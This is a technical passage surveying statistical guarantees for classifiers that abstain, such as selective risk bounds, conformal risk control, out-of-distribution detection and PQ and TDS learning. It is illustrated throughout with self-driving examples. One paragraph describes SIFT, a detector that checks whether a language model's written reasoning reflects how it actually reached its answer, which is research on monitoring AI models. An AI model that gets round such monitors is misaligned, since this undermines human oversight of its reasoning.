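*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a strategy that needs no probability estimates. The learner starts with a fixed class of classifiers and discards every one that gets a training example wrong. It answers a new input only if all the remaining classifiers give the same answer.

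If the true rule is in the class and the labels are correct, this strategy never makes a mistake. The true rule gets every training example right, so the learner never discards it. When all the remaining classifiers agree on an input, they agree with the true rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with the same certainty can accept more inputs, because if two remaining classifiers disagree on an input, either could be the true rule, and any answer might be wrong.

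For example, suppose the sun blinds a camera only when its height is between two unknown angles, and the class contains every possible interval of angles. The recordings show glare at 5° and 7° but none at 2° or 11°. Every interval consistent with these recordings contains 5° and 7° and excludes 2° and 11°. The system therefore predicts glare from 5° to 7° and no glare at 2° or below and at 11° or above. It abstains between 2° and 5° and between 7° and 11°, where the consistent intervals disagree.

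New recordings that fall in the gaps narrow them. If m recordings are scattered evenly over the whole range of angles, the gaps take up about 4/m of that range, or 0.4% after 1,000 recordings.

But if none of the recordings shows glare, the system has to reject every new input. A very narrow interval could fit around any angle that nobody has recorded, so some remaining classifier always predicts glare there and others don't. Hanneke (2011) works out this example in *Rates of convergence in active learning* and finds that the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the width of the true interval. If glare occupies one part in 10,000 of the range, 3,000 recordings have a 74% chance of missing it. The first recording of glare raises the acceptance rate from zero to almost 100%, because every remaining interval must include that angle and fit between the nearest recordings without glare.

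When the class contains a finite number of classifiers, the acceptance rate always grows with the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the rejected share after m examples is at most

(0.693 N + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where N is the number of classifiers or the number of distinct inputs, whichever is smaller. They also show that, apart from constant factors, no better bound is possible for finite classes in general.

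The missing mass from the previous section is a special case. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of input, and the class allows every way of labelling them. An example of one kind then gives no information about the others, so the learner accepts exactly the kinds it has already seen. The share it rejects is the missing mass, which the formula puts at 0.7% or less after a million examples, with 95% confidence. A learner can accept kinds it hasn't seen only if the class lets it infer their labels from the kinds it has.

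Even a simple infinite class of classifiers can keep the acceptance rate at zero, however many examples the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener take inputs from two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the curves in ")(", with a straight line between them separating the two labels. A new point on an arc always sticks out a little beyond the sampled points on either side of it. One straight line can therefore fit all the data but cut off the new point, while another fits the data without cutting it off. Because these lines give the new point different labels, the learner rejects it.

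The class of straight lines has a VC dimension of only 3. VC dimension measures how rich a class is and determines how many examples ordinary learning needs. By a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote, any straight line that fits 10,000 such examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%, with 95% confidence. A learner can therefore make very few errors and still be unable to rule out an error on any particular input.

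The acceptance rate depends on how many of the examples are needed to determine the set of remaining classifiers. In the glare example, four recordings are enough: the two at the ends of the observed glare and the nearest one without glare on each side. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, prove that the rejected share is at most roughly this number divided by the total number of examples, m, multiplied by a constant and a logarithm. If four recordings among 100,000 are needed, the bound is about 0.5%. If no recording shows glare, the bound is useless because all 100,000 are needed, since each one excludes glare only at its own angle.

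The rejection rate falls almost as fast as 1/m if the number of decisive examples grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this holds for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Real driving data might resemble the clusters more than the arcs in some respects, but a rare hazard is more like the narrow band of glare.

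Real labels also contain mistakes, and the true rule may not be in the class. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under a condition on the noise, a learner can still match the best classifier in its class on the inputs it accepts, while the share it rejects shrinks as data accumulate. This guarantee is much weaker than zero error, because the best classifier in the class may be wrong about a rare kind of case. Their strategy is also hard to compute, so they use an approximation in practice.

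Strict agreement would not work for large neural networks. They can fit almost any labels, so for nearly every new input, some network probably fits the training data but gives the wrong answer. Developers sometimes train several networks and abstain when the networks disagree, but all of them can make the same mistake.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

The practical alternative is to allow some errors but limit how often they occur. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, gives a procedure for this called selection with guaranteed risk. It requires a trained classifier, a target for the selective risk, and a set of labelled examples held out from the classifier's training.

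1. Give each held-out input a confidence score, such as the probability that the network assigns to its most likely answer, and sort the inputs by score.
2. Set a threshold at the middle of the list. Count the inputs above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. With k errors among n accepted inputs, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability, taken from the binomial distribution.
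4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining part of the list each time. Return the last threshold with its bound.

The small probability in step 3 is the total allowed chance of failure divided by the number of thresholds tested. With 10,000 held-out inputs, the search tests 14 thresholds, so for 95% confidence the allowed chance of failure in each test is 5%/14, or about 0.36%. If the first threshold accepts 5,000 inputs with 10 errors, the observed error rate is 0.2% and the bound is about 0.44%. A developer with a target of 0.5% could then try a lower threshold.

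In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 25,000 held-out images. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 2% while accepting 59% of the images with one network, ResNet-50, and 54% with an older one, VGG-16. On separate test images, the error rates were 1.9% and 1.8%. When they counted only the network's best guess, the acceptance rates for the same 2% target fell to 26% and 23%.

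The bound holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score mixes errors with correct answers, so the system must reject more inputs to meet the target. When the system accepted 60% of ImageNet, using the network's top probability as the score gave an error rate of 10% on its best guess. A score that measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off gave more than 20%. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that recalibrating a model's probabilities isn't enough to correct errors in how it ranks inputs.

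The published proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, which is a weakness because the search sets later thresholds based on the errors at earlier ones. This probably makes little difference to the ImageNet results, where the measured error rates stayed below the bounds, but a guarantee for a safety case should not rest on this proof.

### Learn then test, and conformal risk control

Learn then test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this weakness. It tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds the target, and corrects for the number of tests so that the chance of approving any bad threshold is at most, say, 5%. One version tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strict to loose, and stops at the first that fails, so each test can use the full 5% instead of a fraction of it. The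 first threshold shouldn't be too strict, though, because one that accepts only 50 inputs can't be certified to have a selective risk below 5.8% even if all 50 answers are right.

The method also works for other measures of harm, and for several at once. For example, a developer could look for settings that limit both missed pedestrians and needless braking.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and other colleagues published the following year, limits the average of a loss. The loss must never increase as the system becomes more cautious. Selective risk doesn't meet this condition, since a stricter rule may reject correct answers and leave the errors in place. The share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly does meet it. If the system gives k wrong answers on n held-out inputs, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

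(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, this guarantee allows up to nine wrong answers. It is an average over all the held-out sets that the developers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target. Because it only has to hold on average, it needs fewer held-out inputs than a 95% guarantee would. For a target of 0.1%, 999 inputs without a wrong answer are enough, about a third as many.

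*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) lets a detector abstain under a certified limit on its selective risk. The detector checks whether the reasoning a language model writes out reflects how the model reached its answer. Unlike the binomial bound, which holds exactly at every sample size, this guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of a large sample. To maintain it, the detector abstained on 51% of the cases, many more than the team had planned for when it registered its hypotheses. A simple combination of detectors did about as well at equal acceptance rates.

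### What a limit on average errors allows

Suppose developers fix a threshold in advance, and the system accepts 3,000 held-out inputs without an error. By the binomial bound, its selective risk is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. (The bound b solves (1 − b)^3000 = 0.05, which is the rule of three again.) If the system made one error, they would need about 4,700 accepted inputs for the same bound. If they searched for the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, they would need about 5,600 without an error.

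Suppose one accepted input in 10,000 shows a flooded road, and the system is wrong about every one of these. The errors add 0.01 percentage points to the selective risk, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. The held-out set probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is a 74% chance that 3,000 accepted inputs contain no flood. Since floods come in clusters, the chance is higher still if all 3,000 come from one dry month.

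The guarantee is still correct in this case because it limits the average error rate, which is low. A company could even lower the selective risk without changing how the system behaves on floods. If its cars made ten times as many easy trips but drove into the same number of floods, floods would make up one accepted input in 100,000, and their contribution to the selective risk would fall to 0.001 percentage points.

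### Guarantees for a named group

Developers can instead seek a separate guarantee for each group they care about. They apply the binomial bound to that group's accepted examples and may give the group its own threshold. Each guarantee requires as many examples as an average guarantee, but they must all come from that group.

| Error rate to certify within the group, with 95% confidence | Accepted examples of the group, with no errors | Accepted inputs to search through, if the group is 1 in 10,000 |
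|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

These numbers apply only if the system makes no mistakes on the group. A single error raises the first requirement from 29 examples to 46.

Certifying many groups at once takes little extra data per group. For 95% confidence that the guarantees for 10,000 groups all hold, each guarantee may fail with a probability of at most 0.0005%. Certifying an error rate of 1% then takes 1,215 examples of each group, about four times the 299 needed for a single group. Finding the examples is harder. If a kind of event occurs once in ten billion miles, as in the earlier example of a long tail, a fleet needs to drive about three trillion miles to encounter it 299 times.

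Developers don't have to collect examples in their natural proportions. They can search old recordings for floods, or send out cars when it rains, because the guarantee concerns only the error rate within the group. But the floods they collect must be a fair sample of the floods the system will accept in use. A trigger that uploads only the floods it detects would miss the ones that look like wet tarmac, which are probably the most dangerous. Developers also need to know the right answer for each example.

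A system can also meet a group guarantee by rejecting every member of the group. That may be a good solution for floods, as long as the car has somewhere to turn round. The developers would then need to certify how reliably the system rejects floods, and the same numbers apply. If the system rejected all 299 floods it was tested on, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it accepts at most 1% of floods.

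### Why no such guarantee covers every single input

A guarantee of a low error rate on every individual input would be even better, because it would leave out no group. But no method can guarantee this for all possible distributions without abstaining almost everywhere. Suppose the inputs vary continuously, so the data almost certainly don't contain a particular picture of a road, and the system answers "passable" to that picture. If the road in that picture were impassable and everything else were the same, the data would be the same too, so the system would still answer "passable" and be wrong. The same argument applies to every input that the data don't contain. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved similar results for conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of abstaining.

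The proof relies on worlds in which a single picture breaks the pattern of all its neighbours. Such worlds may be very unlikely, and the impossibility result no longer applies if a developer assumes that similar pictures have similar answers. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which the developer can't fully check with the data.

A developer might want a guarantee for every group of inputs above a certain size, whether or not anyone has named the group. This would be stronger than a guarantee for the average input and weaker than one for each individual input. If the selective risk over all accepted inputs is at most one in 100,000, then any group that makes up at least one in 10,000 of them has an error rate of at most 10%. Certifying this takes about 300,000 accepted inputs without an error. Developers would have to search roughly as many inputs to find 29 floods, but the system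 would then have to get only the floods right. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that prediction sets need essentially the same strict guarantee on average, and that no method can avoid this without further assumptions.

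## Guarantees for rejecting inputs unlike the training data

When a taxi service moves to a new city, its cars receive inputs from a different distribution. Guarantees for i.i.d. data no longer apply under this distribution shift. Some of the new inputs may be out-of-distribution, meaning that their source or kind was absent from the training data. The training data give little help in answering these correctly, so the system should at least recognise and reject them.

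### Learning from familiar inputs alone

The simplest plan is to learn what familiar inputs look like and reject everything else, but no algorithm can do this for every distribution, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their model, a learner trains on labelled familiar inputs and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. It has to classify the familiar inputs and flag the others, without knowing in advance what the unfamiliar ones look like or how common they are. The task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in its class, whichever of the allowed distributions it faces.

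Guarantees can fail when inputs that should be rejected look the same as inputs that should be accepted. Suppose all the brown water in a fleet's training data was shallow, and the floods in a new city look the same but are deep enough to float a car. The best rule is to accept these pictures if nearly all the water the cars meet is still shallow, and to reject them if nearly all of it is deep. The training data contain no deep floods, so they are the same in both situations, however many pictures of shallow water are added. The learner therefore picks the same rule in both, and that rule must be far from the best in at least one of them.

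Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs. Since the learner's rule can't depend on α, a single rule has to be nearly the best for both groups, which requires

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

If there is only one familiar class, accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything gives no errors on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, every rule makes some errors on the mixture, so the left-hand side is above zero and learning is impossible. A similar impossibility result applies to ranking inputs by how familiar they look instead of accepting or rejecting them.

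Learning can fail even if the groups never overlap. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but a class of rules with a finite VC dimension can't draw every possible boundary, so no rule in the class can separate some arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues show that detection is unlearnable with such a class if some rule in it accepts infinitely many inputs and every input is rejected by at least one rule.

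A large enough fully connected neural network can learn a task if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures are finite in number, but a one-megapixel colour camera can produce about 10^(7.2 million) of them. Without some assumption about how pictures resemble each other, a learner might need a similar number of examples.

Other conditions allow much faster learning. Under one set of conditions, familiar and unfamiliar inputs together fill a known, bounded space with some minimum density everywhere, and a rule of limited complexity separates them perfectly. A large region without training data must then be unfamiliar, so the learner can identify unfamiliar inputs by elimination, and its excess error falls almost as fast as 1/√n. But requiring a minimum density rules out a long tail of rare inputs. If a harmless kind of junction can be arbitrarily rare, the learner can't distinguish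 a region that hasn't been sampled yet from one that is truly unfamiliar.

Learning is also possible if every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one. A detector that measures how far a new input is from its nearest training examples then becomes reliable as the data grow. This could work for images from a mud-covered lens, which look nothing like a road, but a deep flood can look a lot like a shallow one. Fang and colleagues leave open when a learner can detect unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

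### PQ learning

Developers often know something about the new inputs. Before its cars drive themselves in a new city, a company can record the streets there, even if nobody labels the recordings. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, show how to use such recordings in a model they call PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a rule for which inputs to accept. With high probability,

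(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε.

Q can be any distribution, but the guarantee assumes that the same true rule labels both P and Q, and that this rule belongs to a class with a known VC dimension d. Without the rejection term, a learner could meet the target by rejecting everything.

The error term ε is a share of all the new inputs, so it isn't the selective risk. If ε is 1% and the system accepts 2% of the new inputs, half of its answers could be wrong.

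The earlier example of sun glare shows what the unlabelled inputs add. With no glare in the recordings, a learner that answers only where all consistent rules agree has to reject every new input. But the whole band of glare must fit inside a single gap between recorded angles. Suppose there are 10,000 training angles and 10,000 unlabelled new ones. The learner rejects every gap that contains more than 100 new angles and predicts "no glare" everywhere else. If the glare is in a rejected gap, there are no errors. If it is in any other gap, there are at most 100 errors, or 1% of the new inputs. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 new angles each, and an average gap holds about one ten-thousandth of P, so the learner rejects about 1% of training-like inputs. (If the new angles happen to fill the 99 widest gaps, it is closer to 6%.)

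The general algorithm, Rejectron, begins by accepting everything:

1. Train a classifier h that gets every training example right.
2. Search the class for another classifier c that also gets every training example right, but disagrees with h on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

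This limits errors because the classifiers searched in step 2 include the true rule. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the new inputs and the system still accepted them, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

The algorithm also limits how many inputs from P it rejects. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds. The resulting rule uses few classifiers and rejects none of the n training examples, so it will probably reject few later inputs from P. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it rejects a share of about d/(nε) of them. Lowering ε therefore reduces errors but increases rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

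This rate is slow. Without shift, 10,000 examples were enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 0.7% for a straight line that fits them all. With shift, the published bound requires about 3.8 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to guarantee at most 1% rejections on P and 2% accepted errors on Q. Halving these percentages takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much without shift. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no learner can beat a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q, so recordings of the new city can't replace labelled training data.

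The guarantee requires that the class contain the true rule. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its rejection rate on P and its error rate on Q are both below √(η/8). When η is 1%, at least one of those rates may be 3.5% or more.

### How much a safe system may reject

PQ learning puts no absolute limit on rejections of new inputs. A system that has trained only in Phoenix could reject every picture of a snowbound city and still satisfy the guarantee. This is unavoidable, since the training data may say nothing about snow. Goldwasser and colleagues can bound the rejections only relative to the size of the shift:

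share of Q rejected ≤ share of P rejected + distance between P and Q.

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

A related bound is more informative about partly familiar inputs. If the system rejects 1% of inputs from the training distribution P, then the rejected inputs that are at most ten times as common in the new city as in training make up at most 10% of all inputs there. So a system can move to a city with ten times as much rain without rejecting most of its inputs, provided that the rain looks the same.

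Like a limit on selective risk, the error guarantee is only an average, so a learner can meet it and still get every flood wrong. But developers can treat floods as a separate new distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner gets the guarantee for each distribution if it mixes inputs from P and k new distributions in equal parts and aims for ε/(k + 1) instead of ε. For nine named hazards this takes about 100 times as much data, because the amount needed grows as the square of 1/ε. Someone also has to find pictures of the hazards, though these can be unlabelled.

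Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. In one test, half of the new images were capitals, and in another, half were thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from new ones, and rejected images that looked clearly new. In both tests, the method could reach a low error rate on the new images while rejecting few that resembled the training data.

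SelectiveNet, the network used for comparison, learns from the training data alone when to abstain. It did well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.81% on the images it accepted, although it rejected 46% of all the images in that test. It failed on the copied mistakes. Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, and only the sudden appearance of so many is suspicious. A system can't detect that if it sets its rejection rule before seeing the new inputs.

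The test images were very simple. Goldwasser and colleagues also don't present abstention as a substitute for better data. If a face classifier fails on dark-skinned people because its training data included few of them, they recommend collecting a more diverse sample, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole city

A company might prefer a single decision about whether to launch in a city. Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Adam Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2024, formalizes this decision. The learner receives the same data as in PQ learning, then either rejects the new distribution entirely or returns a classifier whose error rate on it is at most ε. If the new distribution matches the training distribution, the learner must accept it.

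A PQ learner can easily do this job by rejecting the whole city if it would reject too many of the city's inputs. For the reverse direction, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. This direction seems harder because a verdict on a whole city doesn't indicate which streets are the problem.

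Suppose a TDS learner examines m unlabelled inputs. It nearly always accepts if they all come from the training distribution, and often rejects if they all come from the new city. If the training inputs are replaced one at a time with inputs from the new city, the chance of acceptance falls over the m replacements, so at least one replacement must cause at least 1/m of the total fall. The learner's verdict at that position is slight evidence of whether a single input came from the new city.

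The algorithm combines many such weak signals to split the inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use there. Other regions contain almost only new inputs, and the system rejects those. The remaining regions contain almost no new inputs, so any answer is acceptable there.

This construction is efficient only in the theoretical sense that its running time is polynomial. For a TDS learner that uses 10,000 inputs and an ε of 1%, it may need hundreds of millions of successive splits. Its main use is to transfer results from one model to the other, the most important being a negative result about halfspaces.

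A halfspace, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up the input's features with fixed weights and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. By the equivalence, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning a region bounded by about 1/ε halfspaces without any shift. When the proof appeared in May 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time method even for two halfspaces. The obstacle is computing time. Rejectron needs only a moderate amount of data, but its step 2 searches over all classifiers in the class, and there may be no fast way to do that for halfspaces. Fast methods exist if the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, but street scenes are unlikely to follow one.

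*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the standard guarantee for cases where no classifier in the class fits the labels exactly. Suppose the best classifier for the training data has an error rate of 1%, and the best compromise between the old and new data has an error rate of 1% on each. The standard guarantee allows an error rate of 3% plus ε on the new data, and the improved one allows 2% plus ε. But developers generally can't work out the error of the best compromise without labels from the new city, so they could have a correct guarantee without knowing what error rate it allows.

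### Asking for labels

The hardness result for halfspaces no longer holds if the learner may choose some inputs and get their labels. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner that does this before it receives any data from the new distribution. Except with a small probability of failure, it is right about every input it accepts, which is a stronger guarantee than PQ learning requires.

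The method obtains the labels of random points in all directions and averages them to estimate the halfspace's weights. It then accepts only inputs that are clearly on one side of the estimated boundary. Since many training inputs may lie close to the boundary, the method first stretches the space so that a reasonable share of them move away from it. It repeats these steps on the training inputs it has not yet accepted. With 100 features, each round accepts at least 1 in 400 of the remaining training inputs, so about 2,100 rounds are enough to leave fewer than 1%.

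This is a formal analogue of targeted collection. A learner may be unable to solve a problem in a reasonable time from passive data, however plentiful, but can solve it easily with answers to well-chosen questions. This lends some support to the view that which examples developers collect matters more than how many.

The analogy is limited because the learner can ask about any combination of numbers, including ones that correspond to no possible road, and always gets a correct answer. This freedom matters because earlier work found that a closely related task takes exponentially many questions if the learner can ask only about points within a bounded distance. A developer can request more recordings of floods, or simulate them, but can't request the correct action for an arbitrary array of pixels. The proof also depends on the boundary being flat, which lets answers in one place determine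 the answers far away. Developers can't expect a few labels for flooded underpasses to determine what a system should do about a fallen power line.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A car has to decide about each scene as it arrives, without first collecting a batch of similar ones. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies an online version of PQ learning with this restriction. Most inputs may come from one fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others at any time, and the learner is never told which ones were inserted. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. It is penalized for every wrong answer, but for abstaining only when the input came from the fixed distribution.

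A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can limit its errors and needless abstentions to a total that grows as the logarithm of T, the number of inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the total can be forced to grow on the order of √T, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1.

In rough outline, their construction divides a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, one of 1,000 kinds of input is positive, and learning which one doesn't help predict the positive kind in the next block. Only one block contains ordinary inputs, and the learner can't tell which. If it always answers "negative" until it has seen a block's positive kind, it makes about 630 errors. Always abstaining avoids these errors but leads to 1,000 needless abstentions. The adversary can fix its inserted inputs in advance, so it needn't be an intelligent opponent, and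 a long tail of unrelated hazards could have much the same effect.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend this to a whole range of trade-offs. For any a between 0 and 1, and any learner, some sequence of inputs causes on average either at least T^a/32 errors or at least T^(1−a)/2 needless abstentions. For a million inputs, this gives:

| a | Errors | Or needless abstentions |
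|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | at least 3 | at least 5,000 |
| 1/2 | at least 31 | at least 500 |
| 2/3 | at least 312 | at least 50 |

So with a = 1/2, a developer who wants fewer than 31 errors on every possible sequence must accept at least 500 needless abstentions on some sequence. For classes with a VC dimension of 1, an existing algorithm comes close to this trade-off as T grows. But for a million inputs, it guarantees only that there will be at most 2,000 errors and about 14,000 needless abstentions.

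For richer classes, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm keeps both numbers to about T^(3/4), ignoring the VC dimension and logarithms, if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. This is roughly 32,000 each for a million inputs. The algorithm runs a separate learner for each possible guess about which inputs were ordinary and combines their outputs, but there are far too many guesses for this to be practical. For halfspaces in two dimensions, Edelman and Goel reach about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million inputs.

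These models assume that the learner sees the correct label even after it abstains, which ignores the selective labels problem. Yu and Blanchard also analyse a variant in which abstaining hides the label. The bounds still grow with the same powers of T, but they depend more strongly on the VC dimension d. When the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the bound on needless abstentions grows as d^(10/3) instead of d². For d = 10, this makes the bound about 22 times as large, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hidden labels slow this kind of learning but don't prevent it, at least if the learner sometimes answers and the labels it sees are always correct.

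### Systems that act

Unlike a classifier's answer, a car's steering affects its next input, so one bad turn can take the car somewhere its training data never showed. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) adapt PQ learning to systems that copy an expert's actions. The learner receives complete recordings of what the expert saw and did in the training environment, but only of what the expert saw in the new one. For example, a fleet might have its own detailed logs from one city and public dashcam videos, without steering data, from another.

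The result is a driving policy and a rule for when to stop. The system must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

The SeqRejectron algorithm collects all the policies that match every recorded action, then chooses one to drive and a few others as validators. The car continues as long as all the validators would take the same action, and otherwise stops.

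A small number of validators is enough. Suppose the expert's policy and 99 validators were drawn at random from the same pool. Each would be equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the expert would disagree before any validator did on at most 1% of trips. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to choose validators that work about as well no matter which policy in the pool is the expert's.

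Because the method checks a whole trip at once, the amount of data it needs doesn't directly depend on how many decisions the trip contains. Applying Rejectron separately to every decision would multiply that amount by the square of the number of decisions. The method still needs a lot of data. With a million candidate policies, about 5.8 million trips from each environment are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the system stops on at most 0.7% of trips in the training environment. The same guarantee limits the system's extra cost before stopping in the new environment to at most 2.8% of the highest possible cost of a trip.

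These figures apply to an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. When the expert varies, as human drivers do, differences between policies accumulate over a trip even though each is too small to be alarming. Goel and colleagues' method stops when the accumulated difference passes a threshold. The number of labelled examples needed for a varying expert grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for a predictable one, and with their method it may grow as fast as 1/ε⁵.

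The basic guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the car stops, so the car could stop in the middle of a junction or halfway into a flood without penalty. Goel and colleagues therefore consider a version in which a human driver takes over and the system is also penalized for what goes wrong during the rest of the trip. A system that meets this standard can only rarely hand over situations the driver can't rescue. This describes safe abstention for a car much better, but it assumes that an expert is ready to take over immediately, which isn't true of an empty taxi.

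### When developers know how common unfamiliar inputs are

Another kind of guarantee limits the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) calls these inputs aliens. Its method requires a dataset without aliens and an unlabelled dataset in which a known share α of the inputs are aliens.

Suppose aliens make up 1% of the mixed set (α = 1%), and a detector flags 5% of the clean inputs and 5.9% of the mixed ones. Ordinary inputs in the mixed set account for 99% × 5% = 4.95 percentage points of the flags. The remaining 0.95 points must come from aliens, so the detector flags 95% of them, a rate that can be calculated without identifying any individual alien.

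The calculation is very sensitive to α. If the developers believed that α was 0.95%, they would conclude that the detector flags 99.7% of aliens, when it really flags 95%. Overestimating α is safer. If they believed that it was 2%, the detector would seem to flag only half of the aliens, so they would lower its threshold and accept more false alarms. An upper bound on α is therefore enough for safety, but *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* leaves open how to estimate a tight one from the data.

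A fleet operator could have people review a random sample of recordings for aliens, meaning inputs unlike the training data. If they find none among 3,000 recordings, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of aliens, with 95% confidence. This works only if the reviewers would recognise an alien and the recordings don't all come from, say, one dry month.

Estimating the detection rate also takes a great deal of data when aliens are rare. In the example, the developers would need about 5.6 million mixed inputs for a typical error of one percentage point. If aliens were 100 times rarer, at one in 10,000, they would need about 56 billion, because the number of inputs needed grows as 1/α², where α is the fraction of aliens. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* concludes that where a single missed alien is dangerous, developers have little choice but to collect more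 data or tolerate more false alarms.

The guarantee also holds only if future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. A detector that catches 95% of last year's aliens might miss every example of a new kind.

### Large networks and unavailable inputs

None of these guarantees is currently much use for a large neural network. Rejectron fails for the same reason as strict agreement. Its search could find a network that fits all the training data but disagrees with the original on nearly every new input, and the system would then reject nearly everything. SeqRejectron's bound depends on the number of candidate policies. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the calculation that gave 5.8 million trips gives about 5 × 10^15 trips, which would take about 180 million years at half a million trips a week. The true requirement may be far smaller, because training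 doesn't pick networks at random from all the possible ones, but nobody has turned that into a bound developers could use.

PQ learning, TDS learning and selective imitation also need recordings from the new environment. A company can get these for a city it plans to enter next year, but not for a type of vehicle that nobody has built yet or a storm worse than any on record. The online models need no recordings in advance, but they allow hundreds of errors or thousands of needless abstentions in a million inputs, and on a road one error can be fatal. For large networks and hazards that nobody has recorded, developers have to rely on detectors without a useful guarantee, which they can test only on the unfamiliar inputs they already have.

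## Experiments that increase the amount of training data

Developers can measure how much a large network gains from more field data, although theory can't yet predict it. They train the same kind of model on 10,000 recordings, then on 50,000 and so on, and test each version on recordings that none of them was trained on. If the error falls along a regular curve, they can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law, and estimate how much the next million recordings would reduce the error.

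For driving, the answer depends heavily on the test. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene without driving it, and is scored on the distance between its path and the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so a small steering error changes what it sees next. Open-loop tests are easy to run, but they give the same score to two paths half a metre from the human's, even if one is safe and the other clips a parked lorry.

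### From 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues from the carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used 30,000 hours of driving from a dataset called ONE-Drive. They cut the recordings into 4 million demonstrations, averaging about 27 seconds each, and trained the same network design on six amounts of data, starting at 10,000 demonstrations. The network learned by imitation, meaning it was trained to reproduce the human driver's path.

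In the open-loop test, the average error was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes about 40 times as much data. The exponent is close to the 0.2 that sampling theory gives for a power-law tail with β = 1.25. This may be a coincidence, because the error is an average distance between paths, not a count of unseen cases.

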